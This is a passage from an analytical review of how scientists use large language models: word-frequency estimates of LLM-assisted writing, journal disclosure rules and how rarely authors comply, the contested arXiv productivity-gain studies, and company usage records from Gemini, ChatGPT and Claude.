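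A fall in the frequency of words typical of LLM writing no longer means that scientists are using LLMs less. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, tracked 31 such words in 1.8 million engineering articles. Their frequency peaked in June 2025 and had dropped by about 12% by December. But "showcase" and "crucial" were falling while "robust" and "paradigm" rose, which looks more like a change of vocabulary than a return to writing without LLMs. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, found that signs of LLM use had recently declined in summaries of grants from the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, but were still rising in those from the US National Institutes of Health. It seems unlikely that only biomedical researchers, whom the NIH funds, kept using LLMs.

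The opposite error is also possible, because people may pick up an LLM's vocabulary and use it unaided. Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that the same words have become more common in spontaneous academic talk on podcasts. They also studied 44 years of papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and found that the prose had begun to grow denser before ChatGPT was released. But a general drift towards formal English probably doesn't explain the rise in marker words. In Cokyasar's abstracts, the marker words were 82% more common than their earlier trend predicted, while four equally formal control words, including "moreover" and "holistic", were 16% less common.

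### Nine papers in ten

Holzwarth and colleagues set out to avoid guessing the LLM frequency. They took 1.19 million English-language papers from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research, published from 2017 to 2025 and divided into the usual introduction, methods, results and discussion. They started from 379 words that had become suspiciously common in 2024, and counted the papers that contained at least one word from a chosen list. If *q* is the share of papers that contain one, and *p* is the share that the 2018–2022 trend predicts, then

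share of papers with LLM use ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

This is the mixture formula with the LLM frequency set to its maximum, 100%. For "these", it gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. With a longer list, nearly every LLM-assisted paper will contain at least one of the words, so the minimum comes close to the true share. If the list is too long, however, nearly every human paper will contain one as well, and the words no longer distinguish the two groups. The team therefore tried lists of different lengths, discarded the unstable results and kept the highest of the rest.

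The result was 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. The team repeated the analysis on random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract, because a long section is more likely to contain a trace of LLM use.

| December 2025 | Signs of LLM use anywhere in it | Signs of LLM use in a random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
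| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

Nine papers in ten had some LLM text (bottom row), but a passage picked at random from a paper had only a 40% chance of showing signs of it. The high figure for discussions matters if writing is a form of thinking, because the discussion is where authors work out what their results mean.

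The estimates for 2025 as a whole varied widely by country, from 85% for South Korea and 82% for China to 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all others. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in papers from the same archive and found a much smaller gap in the same direction. By 2024, that share had grown from 4% to 20% in non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in English-speaking ones.

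The British figure should be treated with caution, partly because British authors already used the marker words often. Judging from the published numbers, about 93% of British papers would have contained a listed word without any LLM use, and 95% did. The estimate depends on that two-point difference, so a small error in the expected share would change it considerably. If the expected share were 92%, the estimate would rise from 28% to about 38%.

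The 89% estimate has a similar but milder weakness. It relies on a trend line that ends in 2022 to predict how people would have written three years later. The team tested its method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation supplied the correct human frequencies, so it did not test the trend line. The estimate is too high if scientists have absorbed many of an LLM's habits, and too low if many of them delete the telltale words. Publishers' surveys offer some support for it, since over 70% of respondents told Wiley in mid-2025 that they used LLMs for help with writing.

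The estimate rose from 13.5% to 89% in a year partly because the method changed. For abstracts from 2024, where Kobak and colleagues had found at least 13.5%, the new method gives 31%. Searching whole papers from 2024 instead of their abstracts raises that to 52%. Only the remaining increase, from 52% to 89%, reflects change over time. Gray's estimate for 2024, about 12% of papers in all fields, was low because Gray counted only papers with at least two marker words and assumed that those words would have kept spreading at their fastest earlier rate even without LLMs.

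Gray's data are still useful for comparing fields. Papers with two or more marker words were 3.7 times as common in 2024 as in 2016–2022 in engineering, 2.9 times in computer science, and 1.3 times in philosophy, history and law. Gray suggests that scholars in the humanities may resist LLMs because their papers make the argument through the text itself. Mathematics was high in Gray's count but lowest in the study by Liang and colleagues, so rankings of fields also depend on the method.

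### A comma or an argument

None of these methods can distinguish a grammar fix from an argument written by an LLM. An LLM asked to correct a paragraph will often rephrase the sentences too, using the same words it would have used if it had written the paragraph itself. Liang and colleagues tried to exclude basic corrections of spelling and grammar, but their category of modified text still ranges from summaries of the author's own prose to paragraphs generated from an outline. He and Bu (2025) acknowledge in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that they cannot distinguish permitted polishing from text generation that breaks a journal's rules.

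Marker words can also mislead readers about how much of the research an LLM did. If Marta writes her paper alone and has an LLM smooth the English, the paper may be full of marker words. If an LLM does her whole analysis and drops the six gardens, but Marta writes the paper herself, it will contain none. People concerned about responsibility and learning should worry about the second case.

Word counts can show whether scientists now state their claims differently. In Cokyasar's engineering abstracts, softening words such as "may" were 13% less common than the trend predicted, and emphatic words such as "clearly" were 20% more common. An LLM that smooths Marta's sentences could overstate her claims in the same way. Softening words did not decline in the body of the articles, so authors or their LLMs may be overselling mainly in the abstract. The study had no comparison group of writers without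 access to LLMs, so it cannot establish the cause.

### What journals require

Most journals now require authors who used an LLM to say so and to state what they used it for, which the text itself may not reveal. In January 2025, He and Bu checked the policies of 5,114 leading journals. They found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. They could find no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

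Journals agree less about what authors may do. According to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026), 77 of the 97 neurology journals with AI guidelines allow AI-generated content. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (2026) found that 22 of 84 endocrinology journals allow it and 38 forbid it. Journals also differ on where authors should disclose AI use. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), an audit of orthopaedic and general medical journals, found that some want the statement in the methods section and others want it in the cover letter, which readers never see.

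Many publishers exempt copyediting from disclosure, but the exemption is hard to apply. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure for using AI to "edit" but not for "checking grammar", and an author who pastes a paragraph into an AI tool may get both at once.

### How often authors comply

He and Bu found that 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI writing assistance. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimated that 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. LLM use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

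The 0.1% figure is probably too low, because He and Bu could download mostly open-access papers. Cokyasar drew a random sample that included subscription articles and found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering papers from 2025. Four in five of those disclosures came from a single publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on AI. Without Elsevier, the rate was 1.3%.

Authors seem much more likely to disclose AI use when asked clearly. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined disclosure at two computer science conferences. ICLR 2026 encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, and 64% of submitted papers had a disclosure. EMNLP 2025 let authors disclose in a checklist or the main text, and 40% of accepted papers did. Computer scientists may also be less embarrassed about using AI than engineers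 or doctors are.

Many authors who use AI don't say so even when asked directly. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, describes a study of 7,177 manuscripts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research in early 2024. A detector flagged 36% of the abstracts, but only 9% of authors said they had used AI when asked on the submission form. Some of the flags must have been wrong, but errors could explain the whole gap only if the detector had flagged about 30% of the abstracts written without AI.

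### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suspect that many authors don't disclose AI use because they don't know the rules or fear that reviewers will doubt their originality. Matsubara describes a worse problem for people who write in a second language. If they disclose that they used AI to polish a manuscript, it may get a lower score, but if they submit it in clumsy English, they may be asked why they didn't use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing translation also reveals that English is not the author's first language, which could expose the author to prejudice in peer review. Gray cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which about half of all LLM use went undisclosed, and more than three quarters among doctoral students and other early-career researchers.

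Whether researchers are right to fear disclosing AI use seems to depend on what they disclose. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses evidence from non-experts and suggests that merely learning that a researcher used AI can lower people's opinion of the researcher and the work before they learn how anyone checked it. But in an experiment that Mohapatra and Pruthi describe, readers rated abstracts labelled as human-written and LLM-edited highest for clarity, and those labelled as entirely LLM-written lowest for quality and trust. An author who used an LLM only to fix grammar would therefore do well to say exactly that, while an author who had it write the whole text has an incentive not to disclose it.

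In August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction. But editors can rarely prove undisclosed AI use in a single paper with today's classifiers, so the threat of retraction is a weak deterrent.

### What the statements say

Mohapatra and Pruthi also examined what disclosures contain. They used an LLM to sort 13,867 statements from the two conferences and checked its work against human readers. They compared the results with a survey of 109 computer scientists, who had rated how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks. Respondents most wanted disclosure when AI was used to generate synthetic data, develop theory or propose hypotheses, and cared little about disclosure of editing.

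The disclosure statements were mostly about editing. Of those from ICLR, 96.5% mentioned editing, 16% code and about 2% synthetic data. This may only reflect how common editing is. Gray suspects that authors underreport text generation, because about 80% of disclosing authors in an earlier study reported proofreading or editing and only 3.5% reported text generation, a much higher ratio than in surveys of what researchers do. Both explanations are probably partly true.

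Many disclosure statements also lacked the detail needed to assign responsibility. In the survey, 71% of researchers expected authors to declare that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did so. One more complete statement appeared word for word in 95 different ICLR submissions. It listed what the LLM had done, denied that the LLM had influenced the ideas or analysis, and accepted full responsibility. A detector flagged the statement as AI-generated.

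Gray proposes requiring a declaration in every paper, even if it only says that the authors used no tools. Authors who would willingly omit a disclosure may hesitate to make a false one. Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template in which authors list the tasks they gave to AI and explain how they checked the results. Both would improve on a sentence about readability, though authors could copy a template as easily as they copied that model statement.

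A good disclosure template would require Marta to say that an LLM wrote her analysis script, so a sceptical reader would know where to look. She still wouldn't report that the script dropped six gardens, because she can only disclose the decisions she noticed.

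## Publication records: output, quality and citations after LLM adoption

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers that have usually not yet been peer reviewed, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) reports these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and says that AI tools contributed to the increase. The figures imply growth of about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and 40% a year from 2024 to 2026.

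LLMs are an obvious possible explanation for the increase, but AI has also become a very popular research topic. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026). To find out whether LLMs help individual scientists publish more, researchers have to follow authors over time and compare those who use an LLM with those who don't.

### Two million preprints

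Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

The team ran a detector on every abstract and dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the month of their first flagged abstract. They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output after that date with the change among similar authors whom the detector never flagged. They excluded the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result.

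After scientists adopted LLMs, their output was higher by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues warned that they had not shown that LLMs caused the increase. For example, a scientist with a backlog of finished results might use an LLM to write them up, in which case the backlog would explain both the LLM use and the additional papers.

### A gain from nothing

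Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more basic problem. The method would report a gain even if LLMs did nothing at all and the detector flagged papers at random. Their argument has four steps:

1. The more papers an author posts in a month, the likelier it is that the detector flags at least one. If it flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag among *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.
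2. The month before an author's first flag contains, by definition, no flagged papers. Months without flags tend to be months with few papers, so output in that month is unusually low.
3. The months after the first flag can contain flagged and unflagged papers alike, so output there is normal.
4. The study measures the gain by comparing the later months with the month before the first flag. It therefore compares normal months with an unusually poor one, and finds an increase.

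Suppose that 1,000 authors each post one paper a month on average, at random times, and that a detector flags 14.7% of papers at random. In an ordinary month, these authors post 1,000 papers, of which 147 are flagged. The month before each author's first flag can't include any flagged papers, so the authors post only 853 papers in that month. Afterwards they are back to 1,000 a month and seem to have become 17% more productive.

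In general, if output averages *μ* papers a month and follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for events that happen at random times), the month before the first flag averages *μ*(1 − *p*). Studies of this kind measure gains in log points, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two levels of output. The false gain is

ln[*μ* / (*μ*(1 − *p*))] = −ln(1 − *p*)

The false gain depends only on the flag rate, because the author's productivity cancels out. For a flag rate of *p* = 0.147, it is −ln(0.853) = 0.159 log points, or about 17%. It never fades, because every later month is compared with the same artificially low baseline. The comparison group does not remove it, because the detector never flagged those authors. All their months are equally short of flagged papers, so their output looks flat.

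Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. When they dated each author's LLM adoption from the first flagged paper, they found a statistically significant productivity gain 99.8% of the time. When they assigned adoption dates at random, they found one 4.9% of the time, about what chance would produce.

They also rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv's records and found an average productivity gain of 0.36 log points. Then they replaced the LLM detector with flags unrelated to LLMs and still found gains. Random flags gave 0.30. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37 on average, and "data" alone gave 0.40, an apparent productivity gain of about 49%. The LLM detector itself gave 0.11 when they applied it to papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed.

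Renault and colleagues argue that a rise of this shape would appear whether or not LLMs changed output. They don't argue that LLMs leave output unchanged, and none of this shows that they do.

### What is left of the gain

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the artifact is real but can't explain the whole association. They objected first that the test with fake flags didn't fully exclude the real effect. If LLMs raise output, adopters post more papers and so collect more flags of any kind, including random ones. They found adopters over-represented among authors with fake flags by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5.

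The false gain depends on the flag rate, so they then flagged papers at random at the same rate as their LLM detector, which flagged 14.7% of papers at a loose setting and 5.4% at a strict one. The detector still showed a larger gain than the random flags, by 0.119 log points at the loose setting and 0.183 at the strict one.

Another test matched newly flagged authors to authors who had posted the same number of papers that month but had not yet been flagged. Selection lowers the starting month in both groups, so the artifact cancels out. The remaining gain was 0.068 log points. This is probably an underestimate, because the comparison group includes future adopters, who would also get any real benefit.

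| Estimate | Log points | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, as rerun by Renault and colleagues | 0.36 | 43% |
| False gain predicted by the formula at a flag rate of 14.7% | 0.159 | 17% |
| Excess over random flags, loose setting | 0.119 | 13% |
| Excess over random flags, strict setting | 0.183 | 20% |
| Comparison group that includes future adopters | 0.068 | 7% |

The team also compared the output of authors flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, which avoids the bad starting month. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on the setting, but this comparison has no control group, so it includes any general rise in posting over those two years. The team found no gain when they repeated their alternative tests on data from before ChatGPT.

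By a rough calculation from the two teams' results, about two thirds of the gain on arXiv came from the way Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption, an artifact they call small relative to the gain. In the tests by Renault and colleagues, random flags produced a gain of 0.16 log points at a flag rate of 10% and 0.31 at 20%, so at 14.7% they would produce about 0.23. Adding the excess of 0.119 gives 0.35, close to the 0.36 from the rerun. The formula alone would put the artifact's share a little under half. The true share may lie in between, since random flags could pick up some of the real effect, but the formula's estimate is too low if authors post papers in bursts.

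The critics were right about the method, but some of the association probably remains, as the authors argue. An association of 7% to 20% on arXiv is much easier to defend than 36%. The bigger figures for bioRxiv and SSRN rest on the same dating rule, so they are presumably too high as well. Even the reduced gain may not be an effect of LLMs, because the new tests address only the dating, not why some people adopt LLMs and others don't. The authors explicitly say that they don't claim any of their estimates is causal.

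### Peer-reviewed articles

Getting more articles through peer review is harder than posting more preprints. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) studied peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They classified an author as an LLM-assisted writer if twelve words that had spread quickly since 2021, such as "delve", made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then paired each of these authors with a similar one whose vocabulary had not shifted in this way, for a total of 107,418 researchers.

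Before ChatGPT, the two groups published at the same rate. The LLM-assisted writers then published 19% more than the other group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The matched authors had averaged only 0.64 articles a year, so a 72% gain is about one extra article every two years.

The extra articles did not end up in noticeably worse journals. The average standing of the journals, measured by a citation-based ranking, rose by about 1%. An author's best journal of the year improved by 5% and the worst declined by 3%. Some of that spread is expected when an author publishes more articles, but the best journal was still 2.8% better after the team allowed for the number of articles. This counts against the prediction by Duede and colleagues that scientists will do more work but do it less well. It doesn't refute the prediction, because a journal's rank is a weak indicator of the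 quality of any single article in it.

The study assigns no month of adoption, so the artifact that Renault and colleagues described can't arise in the same form, but a similar one can. Authors whose abstracts contained none of the twelve words before 2023 count as LLM-assisted writers as soon as one of the words appears in any later abstract, and authors with more abstracts have more chances for this to happen. If each abstract had a 20% chance of containing one of the words, an author with two later articles would have a 36% chance of being placed in the LLM group, and an author with six would have a 74% chance. Prolific authors would therefore be overrepresented in that group even if nobody had used an LLM.

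The steady rise from 19% to 72% doesn't rule this out, because the words were also most common in 2025, so articles from that year had the most influence on who was counted as an LLM-assisted writer. It is hard to say how much of the 72% comes from this, but repeating the study with twelve neutral words would give a good idea. Until someone does, the 72% deserves about as much caution as the original 36%.

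### Polished prose stops being a good sign

Editors and reviewers have long used good writing as a rough guide to good research. A scientist who can describe a difficult result precisely has probably thought about it carefully. This guide worked because writing that well took effort, most of which an LLM now removes.

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether complex prose still predicts publication. They scored the complexity of abstracts with the Flesch formula, which is based on sentence and word length, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. In all three archives, papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted.

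Eighteen months is a short time to get a paper published, so publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality. The team therefore repeated the test using reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, which made its reviews public. The relationship reversed again. The timing artifact doesn't affect this finding, because the test compares papers with one another and doesn't use an adoption date.

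Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026, including those the journal rejected. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and abstracts became much harder to read. The team attributes nearly all of both trends to AI-written text. But submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same period, so many authors may have used AI to write papers they would have submitted anyway.

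Editors rejected 69.6% of the papers with the most AI text without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of those with little or none. They invited revisions of only 3.2% of the papers in the first group, compared with 11.9% in the second. Papers that the detector scored between 15% and 30% for AI text did about as well as those with hardly any, but papers that scored between 30% and 70% did clearly worse. This fits the idea that using an LLM to edit a paper does little harm, while using it to write the text does rather more.

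However, when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavy AI text no longer made a significant difference to the decision. People who use an LLM for most of their writing may be those whose papers would have done poorly in review anyway. They may also be under more pressure to publish. Business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts later had a larger increase in AI-written submissions.

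Writing style was never a universal guide to a paper's quality. At *Organization Science*, papers in plainer prose were less likely to be rejected immediately, while in the preprint archives complex prose used to go with success. Still, if editors can learn less from the writing than they once did, they will look for something else. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will turn to the author's reputation and university. An unknown researcher could then use an LLM to produce a fluent paper but no longer stand out by writing well.

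### Writing in a second language

If LLMs mainly make writing easier, people who find English hardest should gain most. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to estimate who was likely to be a native English speaker. After LLM adoption, output by researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions rose by 43.0% on arXiv, 88.9% on SSRN and 89.3% on bioRxiv. Output by researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries rose by between 23.7% and 46.2%. The difference is in the expected direction, although a name is a poor guide to someone's first language.

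The timing artifact could also produce such a difference. The false gain grows with the share of papers the detector flags, and that share will be higher among scientists who use LLMs to fix their English. If the detector flagged 10% of papers in one group and 25% in the other, the method would show gains of 11% and 33%, even if LLMs had helped neither group. In their reply, the authors tested the overall gain but did not repeat the comparison between language groups.

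Filimonovic and colleagues also found larger gains in countries whose languages are very different from English, such as China, Japan and South Korea, and among researchers in the first seven years of their careers. Feng and colleagues used a classifier to sort 69,209 health informatics articles and found that the LLM-assisted ones more often had first authors from non-English-speaking countries. This is limited evidence of a benefit, because if those authors use LLMs more, they will write a larger share of the LLM-assisted articles even if they publish no more than before.

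Records from *Organization Science* are less encouraging. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries faced a much higher risk of immediate rejection, and using AI did not reduce it. Their papers may have been held back by something other than language, or heavy use of AI text may have created new problems. LLMs probably help people who write in a second language finish more papers, but there is little evidence that they help those papers get into selective journals.

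### What adopters read and cite

Kusumegi and colleagues compared the citations of LLM adopters with those of similar authors whom the detector had not flagged. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though this result did not hold on SSRN. The works they cited were also about 0.38 years younger and had slightly fewer citations of their own. These findings contradict the common fear that LLMs will send everyone to the same famous papers because those fill the training data.

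The team also had records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including which search engine each reader had come from. In February 2023 Microsoft added an LLM chatbot to its search engine, Bing, while Google's search engine at first stayed the same. Readers who came from Bing then opened books 26.3% more often than expected from the trend among Google's readers, and shifted towards newer and less cited papers. This is better evidence than the comparison of adopters, because it doesn't depend on a detector and individual readers didn't choose when the chatbot was introduced. Its weakness is that the chatbot may have attracted new people with different tastes to Bing.

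Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted articles had longer reference lists that covered a wider range of topics. Over equal periods after publication, these articles were not consistently cited more or less than others. Scientists can cite more widely even as their research narrows. Filimonovic and colleagues cite a study by Hao and co-authors, which found that AI reduces the variety of topics that scientists pursue as a group.

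This is good news for little-known authors whose books now turn up in reference lists. Whether it is good for attribution depends on why the books are cited. Suppose an LLM suggests a 2019 monograph for Marta's claim about the full moon. If she reads it and finds the idea there, the right person gets credit. If she cites it only because the title sounds relevant, its author receives one of Merton's pellets of recognition for somebody else's idea. Either way, a less cited book gains one citation. Feng and colleagues make a similar point, that a longer bibliography may contain works only loosely connected to the claims they are cited for.

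### Science as a whole

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to check whether long-running trends changed direction after 2022. The papers covered computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. This approach did not require them to identify LLM users.

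Most publication trends did not change much after researchers adopted LLMs. The numbers of co-authors, tables and technical terms per paper kept growing at about the same pace as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike for years, and that trend slowed slightly. Among the exceptions, about a thousand words changed in frequency, the number of papers grew faster in computer science and physics, and reference lists grew faster in the health and life sciences. The number of health and life science papers also jumped in 2023, but Bekkerman and colleagues attribute that to recovery from a slump after the pandemic.

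The results rule out a dramatic change in how papers look by 2025, despite the surge of "delve", but they are compatible with moderate changes, which trends across whole disciplines can easily miss. If a third of authors had adopted LLMs and each produced 13% more papers, total output would be only about 4% higher, less than arXiv used to grow in an ordinary year. Three years of data after ChatGPT are also very few for detecting a change in a trend.

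Most of the preprints studied by Kusumegi and colleagues date from before LLMs could carry out long tasks by themselves, and even Bekkerman and colleagues' data end before the record months of 2026.

### arXiv's submission cap

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

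Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope", studies split into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and using up the moderators' time. Other people's papers could then wait for days or weeks. Duede and colleagues left this burden, which falls on volunteers at arXiv, out of their model.

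Avasthi objects that the cap is based on the moderators' free time rather than the amount of science being done. Someone with automated experiments and AI agents may now go from question to result in days, and a fixed quota restricts that person as much as a spammer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of how moderators can read 40,000 submissions a month.

Submissions rose again in October, the first month under the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that many authors are each submitting a little more, because a limit of two papers each should have noticeably reduced submissions if a few people had caused most of the growth. But this is only one month of data, and co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

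### What a paper count leaves out

Twice as many papers could contain twice as much knowledge, or the same knowledge spread across more papers. Journal acceptance and later citations give some evidence of which has happened, but both depend on human attention, which becomes scarcer as the number of papers grows. A paper count also doesn't measure whether anyone could retrace the work. If Marta's script drops six gardens and a journal accepts her paper without a full explanation of that decision, the paper still adds one to her total, as it would if she had explained it.

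Publication records show even less about learning, because a researcher who learned faster with an LLM and one who merely delegated more could have identical publication lists. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that LLMs might stand in for Crane's invisible colleges by giving outsiders the advice on experiments and unwritten rules that insiders get from colleagues. But in an interview for WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* worried that researchers may no longer gain expertise as they did a decade ago, and said that breakthroughs still depend on human expertise.

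The author-level studies are also likely to miss the people with the most to learn. Filimonovic and colleagues included only researchers who had published both before and after ChatGPT's release. Renault and colleagues, in their reconstruction of the arXiv study, required at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. Someone like Marta, who began her doctorate after LLMs arrived, would not be in either sample.

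## Usage records and surveys: what scientists delegate and what they report

Someone like Marta may not show up in studies of publication records, but if she uses a chatbot, the company that runs it can see what she asks for. In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of how scientists use its models, combining usage records with a survey. These studies are more direct evidence of delegation than counts of the word "delve", because they cover the months of work before a paper exists, but they come from companies that would like scientists to use more AI.

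### Three company studies

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, analysed about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, the company's LLM. Fifteen of the eighteen authors hold posts at Google or Google DeepMind, and the research group MIT FutureTech also took part. To find the scientists, the team first removed educational interactions and those unrelated to work. They then kept the occupations where research is common and used a classifier to pick out scientific work. Removing educational messages makes sense for counting research tasks, but it may also remove a doctoral student's attempts to understand a method. The team also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom.

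Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who had free access to ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. The academics sent 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), and 251 participants answered a survey. The academics had applied to join, so they may not resemble scientists who never applied. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) describes a lottery among eligible applicants for the first places. Comparing the later work of winners and losers would be a good experiment, because a lottery makes the two groups similar, but this study looked only at people in the programme.

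Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September. The sessions came from personal subscriptions, and 78,135 of them were with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic's Analysis of 200,000 Scientific Research Sessions* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences.

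| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 15 million Gemini interactions | 580,186 ChatGPT messages | 207,049 Claude sessions |
| Whose | Users in research-heavy occupations | 1,819 academics who applied for free access | Personal subscribers doing research |
| Survey | 637 US and UK scientists | 251 people in the programme | 528 scientists, mostly active AI users |

To protect users' privacy, OpenAI and Anthropic had software label each message or session, and their researchers saw only the labels, so nobody could check them by hand. *580,000 ChatGPT Messages Reveal How Scientists Use AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese retelling of a *Nature* news story, reports that outside critics consider this a weakness. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. PyTorchKR reports that the classifier identified the scientific field correctly 83% of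 the time and the specific task 69% of the time. The broader patterns hardly changed when the team kept only the sessions that the classifier was confident about.

### What scientists ask for

Writing ranks high in the records of all three companies. In OpenAI's, it made up 26.9% of the average scientist's messages, just behind reading and acquiring knowledge at 27.7%. Requests to carry out a whole research project, Marta's most extreme option, accounted for only 0.4%, according to EconoTimes. But message counts understate how much work scientists delegate this way, because one such request can replace weeks of work and hundreds of smaller questions.

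Anthropic compared the share of sessions devoted to each kind of task with the share of research time that scientists spend on it:

| Task | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

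Scientists used the ordinary Claude app for writing about twice as often as the share of their working time spent on writing would suggest. They used it much less often for data gathering, as expected, since Claude cannot collect data in the field. The comparison is rough because the time estimates come from a catalogue of scientific tasks that its creators built with an LLM, and they leave out teaching and peer review.

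Data analysis ranked first in Anthropic's records, but OpenAI found in an earlier count that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication and least for analysis and calculations, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). OpenAI took a random sample of conversations from 2025 and selected those that needed at least graduate-level expertise.

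Differences in labeling probably explain some of the disagreement. The same OpenAI report, *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), found that these advanced users sent messages about coding nearly 12 times as often as typical users. One classifier could label a request for a script that compares moth counts as coding while another labels it as data analysis. The products also attract different people. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but produced 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions, according to PyTorchKR. Finally, Anthropic counted sessions, so someone who opened fifty counted fifty times, while the OpenAI study of academics averaged over scientists.

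Usage records and surveys also differ on how much scientists draft with AI, and this difference matters more for learning. Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in Anthropic's records, accounting for 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists that February and March, and only a third of those who used AI had ever drafted prose with it. They used it more for writing code and for editing.

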